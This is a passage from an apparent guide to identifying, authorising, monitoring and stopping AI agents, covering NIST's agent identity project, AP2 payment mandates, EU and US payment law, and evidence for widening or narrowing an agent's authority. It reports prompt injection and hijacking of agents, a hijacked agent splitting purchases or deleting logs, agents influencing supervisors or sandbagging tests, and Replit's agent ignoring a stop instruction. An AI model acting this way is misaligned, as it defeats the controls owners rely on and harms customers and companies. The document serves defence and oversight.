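NIST plans to demonstrate how companies can do all this with products already on the market. Booth and colleagues proposed the project in a February concept paper. It would cover identifying and authorising agents, linking them to users, logging their actions and tracking where their data and prompts come from. Possible test cases included office assistants, security agents and agents that develop software. They excluded outside agents from untrusted sources, at least initially. These are probably the hardest to identify, since a company can't inspect or register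 them.

NIST has published a summary of the feedback. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that NIST received about 650 responses, most with dozens of pages of attachments. Ryan Galluzzo, who co-wrote the concept paper, told the Authenticate 2026 conference that more respondents wanted to adapt existing standards than to make a more radical change. They suggested protocols including SPIFFE and WIMSE, a newer effort to identify software across several systems. NIST also drew on the comments for its August warnings about shared logins, long-lived keys and excessive access. It has since decided to include consumer agents in the project.

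*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) argues for radical change, calling OAuth and similar protocols "fundamentally inadequate" for large systems of interacting agents, which may be short-lived and depend on one another. Several companies favour verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that an agent can show to other organisations. Indicio, a digital identity company, argues that these can verify an agent, its instructions and the person or organisation behind it. SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) told NIST that the company's experience with such credentials could be adapted to agents. Both companies work on this technology, so they have an interest in its adoption.

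The majority view seems right for the overnight payment, which needs only existing standards and their extensions. The critics have a stronger case when a chain of agents crosses several companies, because no single authorisation server is then involved in every handover.

The project is still at an early stage. FedScoop reports that NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) outlined a demonstration in software development in September. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), by Booth and three co-authors, set out ten principles. As Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them, each agent should have its own identity that others can trace to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should become involved as the stakes rise. NIST acknowledges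 that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle.

The final product will be a practice guide with example designs and lessons from the laboratory. NIST is reviewing comments as they arrive, and the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists its status as "Soliciting Comments". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI. The concept paper still has "AI" in its title, so a search for the project's documents should include both abbreviations.

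### What authentication cannot show

Every check in the overnight payment can succeed even though the payment is wrong. Suppose a dishonest supplier bills the company for boxes it never delivered, and emails to say that the warehouse is behind with its records and will enter the delivery tomorrow. If the company lets the agent decide whether goods have arrived, the agent may believe this and pay. SPIRE identified the program correctly, the token covered the payment and the log recorded the right agent, but none of this shows that the boxes arrived.

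An attacker may also take control of a genuine agent. In October 2026, thieves hijacked an internal AI tool at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance while stealing from the exchange. Stronger authentication doesn't help once an attacker controls a tool with valid credentials. The damage then depends on what the tool has permission to do.

Participants in NIST's May workshop warned that traditional identity monitoring may miss prompt injection and changes in a model's behaviour, according to ExecutiveGov. A company could look for unusual actions instead, such as an invoice agent opening personnel files. FedScoop recommends reducing or revoking an agent's privileges if its behaviour changes significantly.

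Biometric Update reports that NIST's October principles address the same weakness by separating what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try. If a malicious email leads the invoice agent to treat its limit as $50,000, the checkpoint still enforces the $5,000 limit. The principles also call for a tamper-evident record that the agent can't alter. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could delete the entries showing what it did.

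Attestation covers only the software that the company chose to check. Many agents call a model that runs on a supplier's computers. If the supplier updates that model, the agent may behave differently even though its fingerprint is the same. The same is true if an attacker plants instructions in the agent's memory, or if an employee edits a prompt that the agent loads from a database. The company can partly address this by recording the model version and prompt with each run, and by requiring the agent's owner to approve the agent again when either changes.

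## Proving to an outside party that a person authorised the action

The invoice agent's certificate and tokens work inside the company because the systems there trust the company's own servers. Outsiders have no reason to trust them. Suppose an online shoe shop receives an order at 3 a.m. from an agent it has never dealt with. Before it ships anything, the shop needs to know three things:

- whether the agent is genuine, meaning that it comes from the company it names
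- who the person behind it is, or at least whether a bank knows that person
- whether that person authorised this purchase

A thief can use a genuine agent from a well-known company to spend from someone else's card. Even when the agent is working for a known customer, it can order something the customer never wanted. Card payments have no standard place to record what the customer asked for, because customers normally press "buy" themselves. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) notes that shops, card issuers and card networks don't routinely exchange this information.

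### AP2 with the customer present

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, mainly addresses whether the person authorised the purchase. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides the work among five roles, though one company may play several:

- The **shopping agent** finds the product and places the order.
- The **merchant** sells it.
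- The **credential provider**, such as a digital wallet, supplies the payment details.
- The **payment processor** handles the payment for the merchant.
- The **trusted surface** is the screen where the customer reads and approves a mandate.

The trusted surface must run on ordinary fixed code, with no AI model involved. Otherwise a manipulated agent could show the customer one purchase and obtain a signature for another.

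Each purchase needs two mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent is buying and goes to the shop. The Payment Mandate covers the payment and goes to the credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network. A closed mandate authorises one exact purchase, while an open mandate sets limits for a purchase the agent hasn't found yet.

With the customer present, only closed mandates are necessary. AP2's *Flow Examples* describes the steps:

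1. The agent fills a basket, and the shop returns a checkout document with the items and price, signed with the shop's key.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and sends them to the trusted surface.
3. The customer reads them and approves, for instance with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both with the customer's key. Each mandate includes a hash of the shop's document, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the document. Neither mandate therefore works for a different order.
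4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which verifies it and returns a payment token for this purchase.
5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the shop, which compares the mandate with the current basket.
6. The payment processor checks that the Payment Mandate matches the checkout and takes the payment. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt.

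AP2 acknowledges that an ordinary web checkout can often replace this procedure, since the customer is there to approve the final price anyway.

### AP2 with the customer absent

If the customer wants the agent to buy something later, the trusted surface shows them the limits instead of a finished order. Once they approve, the surface signs two open mandates with the customer's key. These contain the limits, an expiry time and the agent's public key.

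When the agent finds a suitable product, it drafts closed mandates for that purchase and signs them with its own private key. It then presents the open and closed mandates together. The shop, credential provider and payment processor can verify that the customer's key signed the limits, that the limits name the agent's key, that the agent's key signed the purchase, and that the purchase is within the limits.

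| Document | Key that signs it | What the signature shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checkout document | The shop's | The shop offered these items at this price |
| Open mandates | The customer's | The customer agreed to these limits for this agent |
| Closed mandates | The agent's | This agent chose this purchase |
| Receipts | The shop's and the payment processor's | They accepted or rejected the purchase |

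A mandate may be signed with a key that does not belong to the customer. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* allows two arrangements. In one, a bank or other trusted issuer gives the customer a digital credential, and the customer signs with the key tied to it. In the other, the company that provides the agent gets the customer's consent and signs on their behalf. The second is simpler to set up, but the shop has only that company's word that the customer agreed. A shop should check which arrangement produced a mandate before deciding how much to rely on it.

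Some shops receive mandates through the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for connecting agents to shops' checkouts. Under UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension*, once a shop and an agent's platform agree to use mandates, neither may switch back to an unprotected checkout during that session. This stops an attacker from avoiding the checks by leaving out the mandate.

### Shoes for under €250 by Tuesday

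On Friday a customer asks a shopping agent to buy a certain model of running shoe from a named shop, for under €250, by Tuesday. The agent turns this request into limits that software can check.

The open Checkout Mandate names the shop and lists the acceptable items, with a quantity of one. The open Payment Mandate names the shop as the only payee, sets a maximum amount and a last payment date, and refers to the open Checkout Mandate so that nobody can use the Payment Mandate to pay for something else. AP2 amounts are in cents and a payment can equal the maximum, so "under €250" becomes a maximum of 24,999 cents.

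On Sunday night the agent finds the shoes for €240. The credential provider confirms that the amount, payee and date are within the limits and issues a payment token. The shop confirms that it is the named shop and that the item is on the list, and the sale goes through.

If the price is €260, the credential provider compares 26,000 cents with the limit of 24,999 and refuses to issue a token. It must make this comparison in ordinary code, so the agent's reasons don't affect the result, however good they are.

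| What the agent tries to buy | Result | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The shoes for €240 | Passes | Within every limit |
| The shoes for €260 | Fails | Above the maximum |
| The shoes for €245, plus €8 for delivery | Fails | The total is €253 |
| The shoes for €240 and polish for €5 | Fails | The polish isn't on the list |
| The wrong size for €240 | Passes if the list allows that size | The customer never specified a size |
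| Shoes that arrive on Friday | Passes if the agent pays by Tuesday | No standard limit covers delivery |

The wrong size passes because of how the shop matches items. In AP2's *Checkout Mandate*, an item is acceptable if its identifier, often the shop's stock code, is on the list. If each size has its own code and the customer asks for size 42, the agent can list only the code for size 42, and a size 44 will fail. If the customer doesn't mention size, the agent may list the codes for every size, and all of the signatures will be valid even if the shoes are the wrong size.

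"By Tuesday" has a similar problem. AP2's *Payment Mandate* can limit the payment date, but the specification has no standard limit for the delivery date. Developers can add new kinds of limit, but a shop must treat any limit it doesn't recognise as failed. A customer who insists on a delivery date can therefore use the mandate at fewer shops.

The specification defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, but its example shows "100.50". A developer who followed the example and entered 250.00 for the shoes would set a limit of €2.50 in software that counts cents, and the agent would be unable to buy anything. An error that set the limit too high would be more expensive, so developers should test amounts above and below the limit before letting customers use it.

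### A payroll agent with monthly authority

Terminal 3's payroll agent, described earlier, also works within limits that a person sets in advance. Its authority covers only one monthly run, with a ceiling on the combined bank transfer, so the human resources director has to renew it each time.

Suppose base salaries total $400,000 and the director allows a margin of 5%, so the ceiling is $420,000. If an attacker gained control of the agent after the director had authorised the July run, the attacker could send at most $420,000. A standing authority for the year with the same monthly ceiling would expose up to $5.04 million if nobody noticed. Renewing the authority each month also gives the director a chance to remove people who have left.

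The director's monthly authority resembles an AP2 open mandate with a budget and a short expiry. Secure hardware enforces Terminal 3's terms, but the bank could verify them independently only if it received the signed terms with the transfer. Otherwise, the bank has to trust that the company's controls worked, as it does when a clerk uploads a payroll file.

### Web Bot Auth, Visa and Mastercard

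Several other systems address parts of the same problem. Web Bot Auth is a proposed internet standard for signing web requests. The company that operates an agent publishes its public key on its website, and the agent signs each request with the matching private key. A shop that blocks unknown bots can then recognise the agent and let it in. The signature identifies the company that operates the agent, but contains no information about the customer or what they want.

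Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, released in October 2025, builds on Web Bot Auth. Visa approves agents and lists their keys, so a shop learns who operates an agent and that Visa has vetted it. The agent's signature is valid on one site for a short time and shows whether the agent is browsing or ready to pay. The agent can also send details that help the shop recognise an existing customer. None of this gives the shop a purchase limit signed by the customer.

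Mastercard's Verifiable Intent creates a tamper-resistant record that links a customer's identity and instructions to the resulting purchase. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for passkeys, says that Mastercard developed it with Google and that it is compatible with AP2.

| System | Is the agent genuine? | Who is the person? | Did they authorise this? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web Bot Auth | Yes, it identifies the operator | No | No |
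| Trusted Agent Protocol | Yes, and Visa has approved it | Partly, if the agent sends customer details | Not by itself |
| Verifiable Intent | Only in part | Yes | Yes |
| AP2 | Only that it holds the key in the mandate | Through a credential or the agent provider's word | Yes, within the signed limits |

AP2 is designed to constrain agents whether or not anyone trusts them, and to leave decisions about which agents are trustworthy to other systems. A shop will therefore probably combine systems, for example using Web Bot Auth to decide which agents may access its site and AP2 to decide which purchases to accept.

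### Enrolment and recall

A valid signature shows that someone used a key, but it identifies that person only if an organisation has already checked who they are and tied the key to them. AP2 assumes that this enrolment has happened and doesn't define how to do it.

A bank is well placed to enrol people because it checks their identity when they open an account. It can issue a digital credential to the customer's phone, tied to a key that the phone stores securely and uses only after a fingerprint or face check. When the customer signs a mandate, the shop verifies the bank's signature on the credential and the customer's signature on the mandate.

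The shop may not need the customer's name. In AP2's sample credential, the customer reveals only the last four digits of the card, the card network and a credential number, which is enough to show that a card issuer recognises the customer. A shop selling alcohol would also need proof of age.

Enrolment is an obvious target for fraud. If a thief can add a new phone to someone's bank account with only a stolen password, they can sign mandates that pass every later check. Banks should therefore require stronger evidence to add a phone than to log in with a familiar one.

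In Europe, governments may provide some of the credentials. The EU's digital identity wallets will let people prove who they are from their phones. Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* describes a proposal by the WE BUILD consortium to use the wallets as a basis for identifying agents too. Andrew Shikiar, FIDO's chief executive, says FIDO's main contribution to digital credentials will be a programme for certifying wallets.

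The customer may be needed again after enrolment. If the shoes go up to €260 on Monday, the credential provider can return an error that sends the purchase back to the customer. The trusted surface then shows the exact price, and the customer authenticates again and signs closed mandates for €260. A "yes" typed to the agent in chat wouldn't prove the customer's approval, because a hijacked agent could invent it.

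A shop can also bring the customer back if a request is too vague to fulfil, such as one that doesn't name a specific product. The card issuer can ask for confirmation through 3-D Secure, the existing system that sends online shoppers to their banking app.

The specification is unclear about which error a €260 purchase should produce. One error applies when a verifier can't confirm that a purchase meets the limits, and it allows the purchase to go back to the customer for approval. Another applies when the mandate doesn't authorise the purchase, and it ends the attempt. Companies that want customers to be able to approve a higher price need to agree with their payment providers to use the first error.

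### What payment law requires

EU law requires "strong customer authentication" for most electronic payments that the payer initiates. The payer must prove their identity with at least two of something they know, something they have and something they are. A fingerprint on a registered phone provides two. For online payments, the authentication must also be tied to a specific amount and payee, a requirement called dynamic linking. AP2's *Glossary* explains that this ensures the payer explicitly consents to both.

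AP2 fits this rule well when the customer is present, because they approve the exact price at a named shop. It fits less well when the customer is absent. The customer can authenticate on Friday, before anyone knows the final price, but is asleep on Sunday when the agent knows it. It isn't settled whether Friday's authentication can count for Sunday's payment.

There are ways around this, but none fits perfectly:

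- A shop can charge a card later without new authentication if the customer strongly authenticated when agreeing to the arrangement. Gyms and streaming services rely on this. But the shop has to initiate the payment, and here the customer's own agent does.
- Online payments of up to €30 can be exempt, within limits on their number or total. The shoes cost too much.
- Payment providers with low fraud rates can exempt some payments of up to €500 that they judge to be low risk. A €240 purchase might qualify, but the agent can't count on it.

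EU rules also exempt some corporate payment processes that consumers can't use, if the regulator is satisfied that the processes are equally secure. The invoice agent's transfers might qualify, so the company should ask its bank before relying on the agent's signature. The EU is replacing its payment law, and legislators provisionally agreed on a new regulation in November 2025, so companies should check which rules are in force.

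US federal law has no general equivalent of strong customer authentication for consumer payments. It mainly determines who bears the loss afterwards.

### Who bears a disputed loss

In the EU, a customer's payment provider must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if someone used a lost or stolen card or phone, and more if the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. If the customer denies authorising a payment, the provider has to prove that it authenticated the payment properly. Even then, a record that someone used the card isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer agreed to the payment.

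If a €260 payment goes through despite the €250 limit, the customer has a strong case because the signed mandate shows that they didn't authorise that amount. The provider would probably have to refund them and then seek the money from whoever failed to enforce the limit.

The wrong size is harder to dispute, because the customer authorised a payment for any size, so the mandate is evidence against them. They can probably return the shoes, since EU consumers usually have 14 days to withdraw from an online purchase, but they may have to pay the postage.

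It is least clear who pays when an attacker hijacks the agent and makes it buy something useless within the mandate's limits. The customer signed the mandate but never wanted the product. They might blame the agent's provider, whose contract may limit its liability.

US law can be stricter on customers who hand over access. Under the federal rules for debit cards and bank transfers, a consumer who gives someone access to an account is generally responsible for what that person does with it, even if the person exceeds instructions. The responsibility lasts until the consumer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. Whether an AI agent counts as such a person is unsettled. For credit cards, a consumer's liability for unauthorised use is at most $50, but the parties can dispute whether the agent had apparent authority.

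Business customers often have less protection. EU law lets a payment provider agree with a business to drop some of these rules, including the one that puts the burden of proof on the provider. A company should read its bank's terms before letting an agent pay outsiders.

AP2 is meant to give card networks evidence for settling disputes. It leaves the procedure to them and does not determine who pays. The networks can combine both mandates and both receipts to reconstruct what the customer approved and what the shop sold.

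American Express has gone further by promising that it will in future protect eligible customers from charges caused by an agent's error, according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026). The customer must have authorised a registered agent, and the agent must have sent American Express the customer's authenticated instructions. The customer must also try to return the purchase before claiming, and claims may fail if the instructions were subjective, such as a request for the "best" product.

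These conditions favour precise instructions. A customer who asked for size 42 and received size 44 could point to an error, while one who asked for "really nice" shoes might get nothing. ABC Money also cites an August survey by the payments company NMI, in which 60% of respondents worried that an agent would overspend and 58% that it would buy the wrong item. Mandates deal much better with overspending than with wrong purchases.

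### Stolen keys and repeated purchases

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every AI model and agent as a potential attacker. The damage an attacker can do depends on which key it controls.

A thief who steals the agent's key also needs an open mandate, and can buy only what that mandate allows. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that leaves enough time for the task. The sample mandates in the specification last one hour, but a mandate to buy shoes by Tuesday has to last about four days, which gives a thief nearly 100 times as long to use it.

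A customer's stolen key is worse because the thief can sign new mandates with any limits. A stolen key that an agent provider uses to sign for its customers is worst of all, because the thief could forge consent from every one of them until shops stopped accepting the key. AP2 requires the provider to keep this key where the agent can't reach it.

Copying an old mandate is less useful to a thief. If someone intercepts the mandates for the €240 shoes and submits them with an order for a €240 jacket, the shop refuses the order because the jacket's checkout document has a different hash.

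The hash doesn't stop a hijacked agent from signing a new purchase with the same open mandate. For example, it might buy two pairs of shoes in separate €240 orders, each within the €250 limit, for a total of €480. AP2 requires the agent to wait for a signed rejection of one purchase before it attempts another, but an attacker who controls the agent can ignore that rule. AP2 permits but doesn't require credential providers, networks and payment processors to reject overlapping purchases.

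This seems too weak. The agent's developer can put the signing key behind ordinary code that blocks a second signature, as AP2 suggests. Credential providers should also refuse a second purchase unless the mandate explicitly allows more than one.

Repeat purchases need a running total, like the ones for the invoice agent. A mandate that allows a payment of up to €250 each month for 12 months permits up to €3,000 in total, unless the customer adds a lower budget. All the wallets the agent can pay through must share the running total.

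EMVCo, which manages technical standards for card payments, has proposed "Intent Services" in a draft framework. Shops, card issuers and others could use these services to register a customer's instructions and look up their current state. The draft focuses on recurring purchases, cumulative budgets and what happens after a sale. The public could comment on it until 30 September 2026.

### Limits that the agent drafts

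The agent drafts the mandate meant to constrain it. If it misunderstands the customer or an attacker manipulates it, it may propose a maximum of €2,500 instead of €250. The trusted surface will display that figure accurately, but only the customer can notice the error. People who approve permission prompts often miss dangerous requests, and there is little reason to expect shoppers to be more careful.

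AP2 requires the agent to repeat back what it expects to buy before the customer approves. A trusted surface could also show the most the customer could lose, including repeat purchases, and ask for extra confirmation if that amount is far above what they normally spend. "Up to €3,000 over 12 months" is harder to misread than "€250, monthly".

Some instructions don't fit into a mandate. In one of AP2's examples, a customer wants two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. Software can check the price and the number of tickets, but "near" needs a definition, such as a list of seat blocks. Laurence Booth, who runs the payments company Trust Payments, told ABC Money that establishing what a customer wanted remains one of the industry's hardest problems.

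### What other parties learn

A mandate can reveal more than an ordinary purchase does. A shop that knows a customer will pay up to €250 has no reason to sell for €240. AP2 reduces this problem by keeping the amount limit in the Payment Mandate, which doesn't go to the shop. A shop that processes its own payments still sees the limit, because the payment processor has to check it.

The agent can also hide the parts of a mandate that a verifier doesn't need. If the customer would accept the shoes from any of five shops, the agent can reveal only the shop it chose and replace the rest with hashes. AP2 requires random data in these hashes so that nobody can identify the hidden shops by guessing. It also allows decoy hashes, which conceal how many alternatives there were.

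Other designs share more information. American Express's Intent Intelligence framework gives the card issuer the customer's instructions before the agent buys anything. The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework* explains that this should help issuers detect fraud and prevent disputes. The issuer can also learn what a customer considered but never bought. EMVCo's shared services could create a similar record across many companies, so rules about who may read it and when to delete it will matter.

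### Adoption and standards

On 28 April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that it would develop standards for agents, starting from AP2 and Verifiable Intent. It formed a group on agent authentication, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI. A payments group, with chairs from Visa and Mastercard, is working on secure delegation and proof of authorisation. According to the FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, both groups' specifications are still in development, and the payments group will evaluate AP2 and Verifiable Intent before building on them. The final standard may therefore differ from the current AP2.

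Actual use seems limited. In late July, Lumar, which sells website analysis software, rated AP2 as in "early pilots". It noted long lists of partners but no verified live use by an outside company. DesignRush's *Google, Mastercard Hand AI Payment Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports that Mastercard completed agent-led business transactions in Australia and New Zealand in April. That is much weaker evidence than a service customers use every day. American Express published Intent Intelligence on 13 October and said it had no live integrations yet.

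UCP points out that AP2 contradicts itself about which kinds of signature a shop may use. Depending on the reading, a shop could use one key for both mandates and Web Bot Auth, or it might need two.

Companies are also trying to connect the competing systems. McConvey (2026) reports in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* that the three companies want to simplify agent payments for service providers and marketplaces. In *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards*, PYMNTS (2026) advises shops not to wait for one protocol to win, because probably none will.

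If a company wants its agents to buy from outside shops now, it can get some of the same protection from a virtual card. Many card providers let a customer create one with a spending limit, an expiry date and a restriction to one shop. Such a card would stop the €260 purchase, and the shop wouldn't need new software. The card wouldn't prove to the shop what the customer asked for, so the company should keep its own signed record of the instructions in case of a dispute.

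## Reviewing permissions after deployment

When a company lets its invoice agent pay up to $5,000 unattended, it relies on tests of a particular model and set of tools, run on the invoices its suppliers were sending at the time. The model, tools and invoices can all change within a year, even if nobody changes the permission.

*AI Assurance* (2026) notes that suppliers update hosted models without always publishing what changed, and retire versions within 12 to 18 months of release. According to *VITAL* (2026), an agent's behaviour may also change after updates to its prompts, data sources, tools or the outside systems it depends on. Users change too, and a new clerk may start forwarding contracts to an agent that the company tested only on invoices. Attackers also learn which emails get the agent to do what they want.

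IMDA recommends deciding in advance what will trigger a review. Its list includes model updates, new tools, changes in the business, odd behaviour and new legal requirements. The review might be light for a reworded prompt and full for a new model, while a change that affects high-stakes decisions might require an immediate new risk assessment.

The size of a prompt edit doesn't reliably predict its effect. Adding the three words "avoid late fees" to the invoice agent's prompt could make the agent more likely to guess a missing order number. The company should treat a prompt change as minor only after tests show that the agent still makes the same decisions.

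### The authorisation profile

The World Economic Forum proposes recording each agent's permissions in an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP), with a separate profile for each workflow. Each profile has seven sections, and the right-hand column shows the entries for the invoice agent.

| Section | What it records | The invoice agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A. Identity and scope | Purpose, boundaries and owner | Pays supplier invoices, never wages; the head of accounts payable owns it |
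| B. Operating context | Workflow, users, systems, data and jurisdictions | Invoice mailbox, purchase orders, warehouse records, ledger |
| C. Authority and consequential events | What it may do alone, with approval or never | Pays up to $5,000 alone; larger payments wait; never edits supplier accounts |
| D. Controls and enforcement | How software enforces the limits | The payment checkpoint holds the bank login |
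| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | Test results, and the evidence needed for more authority | Tests passed; conditions for a $20,000 limit |
| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | What has happened and what has changed | New model in March; one duplicate payment in May |
| G. Sign-offs and re-authorisation | Who approved it, and when they must look again | Both owners' signatures; next review in December |

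The agent goes through three phases. The design phase ends at the first gate, when sections A to E are complete and the deployment owner and the separate risk owner have both approved them. The agent can pass the second gate, into live operation, only when the controls work in the real system, the test results meet the thresholds in section E, and monitoring is running. Engineers must also have tested pausing the agent, revoking its access and rolling back its changes. Both owners then sign off again, along with security or compliance staff if the risk is high enough to require it.

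The third phase continues for as long as the agent is in use. The company repeats the original tests at set intervals and logs every material change. The agent needs a new authorisation if its scope, context, tools, authority or risk tier changes, if its behaviour drifts, or after an incident.

The Forum wants profiles to become machine-readable. A program could then compare the checkpoint's settings with section C every night and catch a payment limit that an engineer had quietly raised.

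The profile's main weakness is that the company has to supply all the numbers. The Forum doesn't specify how many tests are enough or how often to review, and it reports no results from companies that have used the profile. A company could complete all seven sections and still write a weak condition for promotion, such as "three months of good performance". Giving every authorisation an expiry date would help, because the agent would then lose its permissions if nobody reviewed them.

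### Evidence for widening autonomy

The Forum recommends widening an agent's authority only when test results support it and the agent has run stably in live operation. The evidence should show that the agent is useful as well as safe, for instance by comparing its accuracy, speed and running costs with those of the people who previously did the work.

IMDA describes how GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, widened access to coding agents. In October 2025, GovTech gave its own developers two agents, for use only on lower-risk systems and without connections to external tool servers, while it built central logging and had testers attack its new safeguards. It is now extending access to developers in other agencies, will later include contractors, and is gradually adding approved tool servers. Starting with its own staff was sensible because GovTech could train and watch them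 most easily. IMDA doesn't report what error rate, if any, GovTech required before widening access.

For an agent that repeats the same kind of action many times, a company can set such a requirement with the "rule of three". Suppose each payment has the same chance *p* of being wrong, and the payments are independent. The chance that *n* payments contain no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

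- (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
- *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small

After 3,000 payments without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. The true rate may be much lower, but 3,000 payments are too few to show that.

At 900 unattended payments a month, the company would reach 3,000 in a little over three months. It would need nearly three years to reach the 30,000 clean payments required to bound the error rate at 1 in 10,000, and by then the supplier would probably have retired the model. A company of this size therefore can't establish a very low error rate from live use alone. Even at 1 in 1,000, it could expect about 11 wrong payments a year, which would cost about $54,000 if each were for the full $5,000.

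The bound also depends on how the company counts.

**Only checked payments count toward *n*.** *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing medical evidence, warns that a finding of no harm means little unless you know how thoroughly anyone looked for it. If the Friday reviewer reads 300 of the 3,000 payments, chosen at random, and finds no errors, *n* is 300 and the bound is 1 in 100. If the reviewer tends to miss half of the errors in the payments they read, the bound is 1 in 50.

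**Similar payments provide less evidence.** Suppose the 3,000 payments went to 30 suppliers, and the agent gets each supplier's invoices either all right or all wrong. The company then has only 30 independent results, and the bound is nearly 10%.

A company should decide beforehand how many payments to count, and keep any failures in the record. If it restarts the count after each mistake and widens the agent's authority once the count reaches 3,000, an agent that gets 1 payment in 1,000 wrong will eventually pass, after about 19,000 payments on average. When the failures are kept, one failure in 3,000 payments raises the upper bound on the agent's error rate to about 1 in 630.

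### Where a clean record stops applying

After a model update, the 3,000 payments are evidence about the old model. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) points out that past trials provide no information about the next one if the failure rate can change arbitrarily between trials. A model update isn't completely arbitrary, since the new version often resembles the old one, but the company has to measure how closely.

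The company can compare the old and new models by replaying old invoices through both. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring drift as the share of cases on which two versions choose different outcomes. If the models disagree about whether to pay, hold or reject 12 of 1,000 invoices, the drift is 1.2%, and someone should read those 12. Some of the changes may be improvements. If the models agree on all 1,000, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.3% on the rate of disagreement for similar invoices. If both models decide to pay but the new one gets the amount wrong, the drift is still zero, so the company also has to check the amounts and accounts.

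*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent as soon as its supplier releases a new model version, until the agent passes its tests again. Agents in the top two risk tiers would get no waivers. This is safe, but it is disruptive if the supplier gives no warning. If the supplier lets customers stay on a fixed version for a while, the company can test the new version before switching and avoid a gap in service.

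**A new task.** The rule of three also works for subgroups such as older patients, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety. The count is the number of people in the subgroup. If only 60 of the 3,000 payments went abroad, the bound for foreign payments is about 5%.

The same problem arises if the company wants to raise the limit to $20,000, because the agent has never made a payment above $5,000 alone. But it has proposed larger payments, and the clerk has checked them. If the company kept the original proposals and the clerk found no errors in 1,000 of them, the bound for larger payments is 3 in 1,000, provided the clerk would have noticed an error.

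A clean record with honest suppliers doesn't show how well an agent resists fraud, and an attacker may get many attempts. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculated how much a clean test record proves about an agent that keeps trying to complete a dangerous four-step task. Suppose the agent failed all ten tests at each step. If every later failure sends it back to the start, this record shows, at 97.5% confidence, that its chance of finishing within 169 attempts is at most 1%. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same record supports that 1% limit for only 10 attempts.

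The calculation assumes that the agent is no more likely to succeed in real use than in the tests, which the tests can't confirm. Still, it suggests a useful precaution against people who attack an agent in stages. After blocking a suspicious request, the company can clear what that conversation added to the agent's memory, so the attacker has to start again.

Showing that fewer than one payment in a million is disastrous would take 3 million payments without a disaster, or about 278 years at 900 payments a month. The loss ceiling therefore has to stay in place however good the record is.

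New kinds of failure also keep appearing for a long time. Li and colleagues studied about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents. An AI judge described the failures, and its descriptions fell into 538 categories. The researchers then sampled the sessions repeatedly to estimate how much testing was needed. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to show, at 95% confidence, that the next session had less than a 10% chance of producing a new kind of failure. The invoice agent would probably need fewer sessions because paying invoices is less varied than coding. However, a clean record can't show how much its first new kind of failure would cost.

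### Narrowing autonomy and stopping an agent

Widening an agent's authority should require evidence and signatures, but narrowing it should require neither, because the person who notices a problem at 2 a.m. may have no time to collect them. The World Economic Forum wants every agent to have a named operations owner on call who can intervene.

IMDA suggests matching the response to the seriousness of the alert. The company might use these rules for the invoice agent:

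| Incident | Response | Who can restore its authority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More invoices than usual fail to match | Look into it at the weekly review | Nobody needs to |
| A duplicate payment, or an attempt to open personnel files | Pause the agent; clerks take over | The operations owner, after finding the cause |
| A payment to an account not on file, or signs that an attacker controls the agent | Shut it down and revoke its credentials | Both owners, through a new authorisation |

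The Forum lists further signs that call for immediate containment, including an agent gathering unusual amounts of data or credentials, trying to influence what its supervisors see, persisting after a reset, or deliberately doing badly in tests. Some of these can have innocent explanations, but a false alarm usually costs little. Pausing the invoice agent for a day delays about 30 payments. If they average $2,000 and every supplier charges a 1% late fee, the pause costs $600.

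Any clerk who works with the agent should be able to pause it, even if only the operations owner can restart it. The systems around the agent have to enforce the pause, since an agent may ignore a typed instruction to stop, as Replit's did.

Revocation should start with the fastest control, the payment checkpoint, which blocks the agent and its sub-agents. The authorisation server then stops issuing them new tokens, and engineers close the agents' accounts in other systems. If an attacker may have been involved, engineers also replace any password or key the agent could read, and copy its memory and logs before deleting anything.

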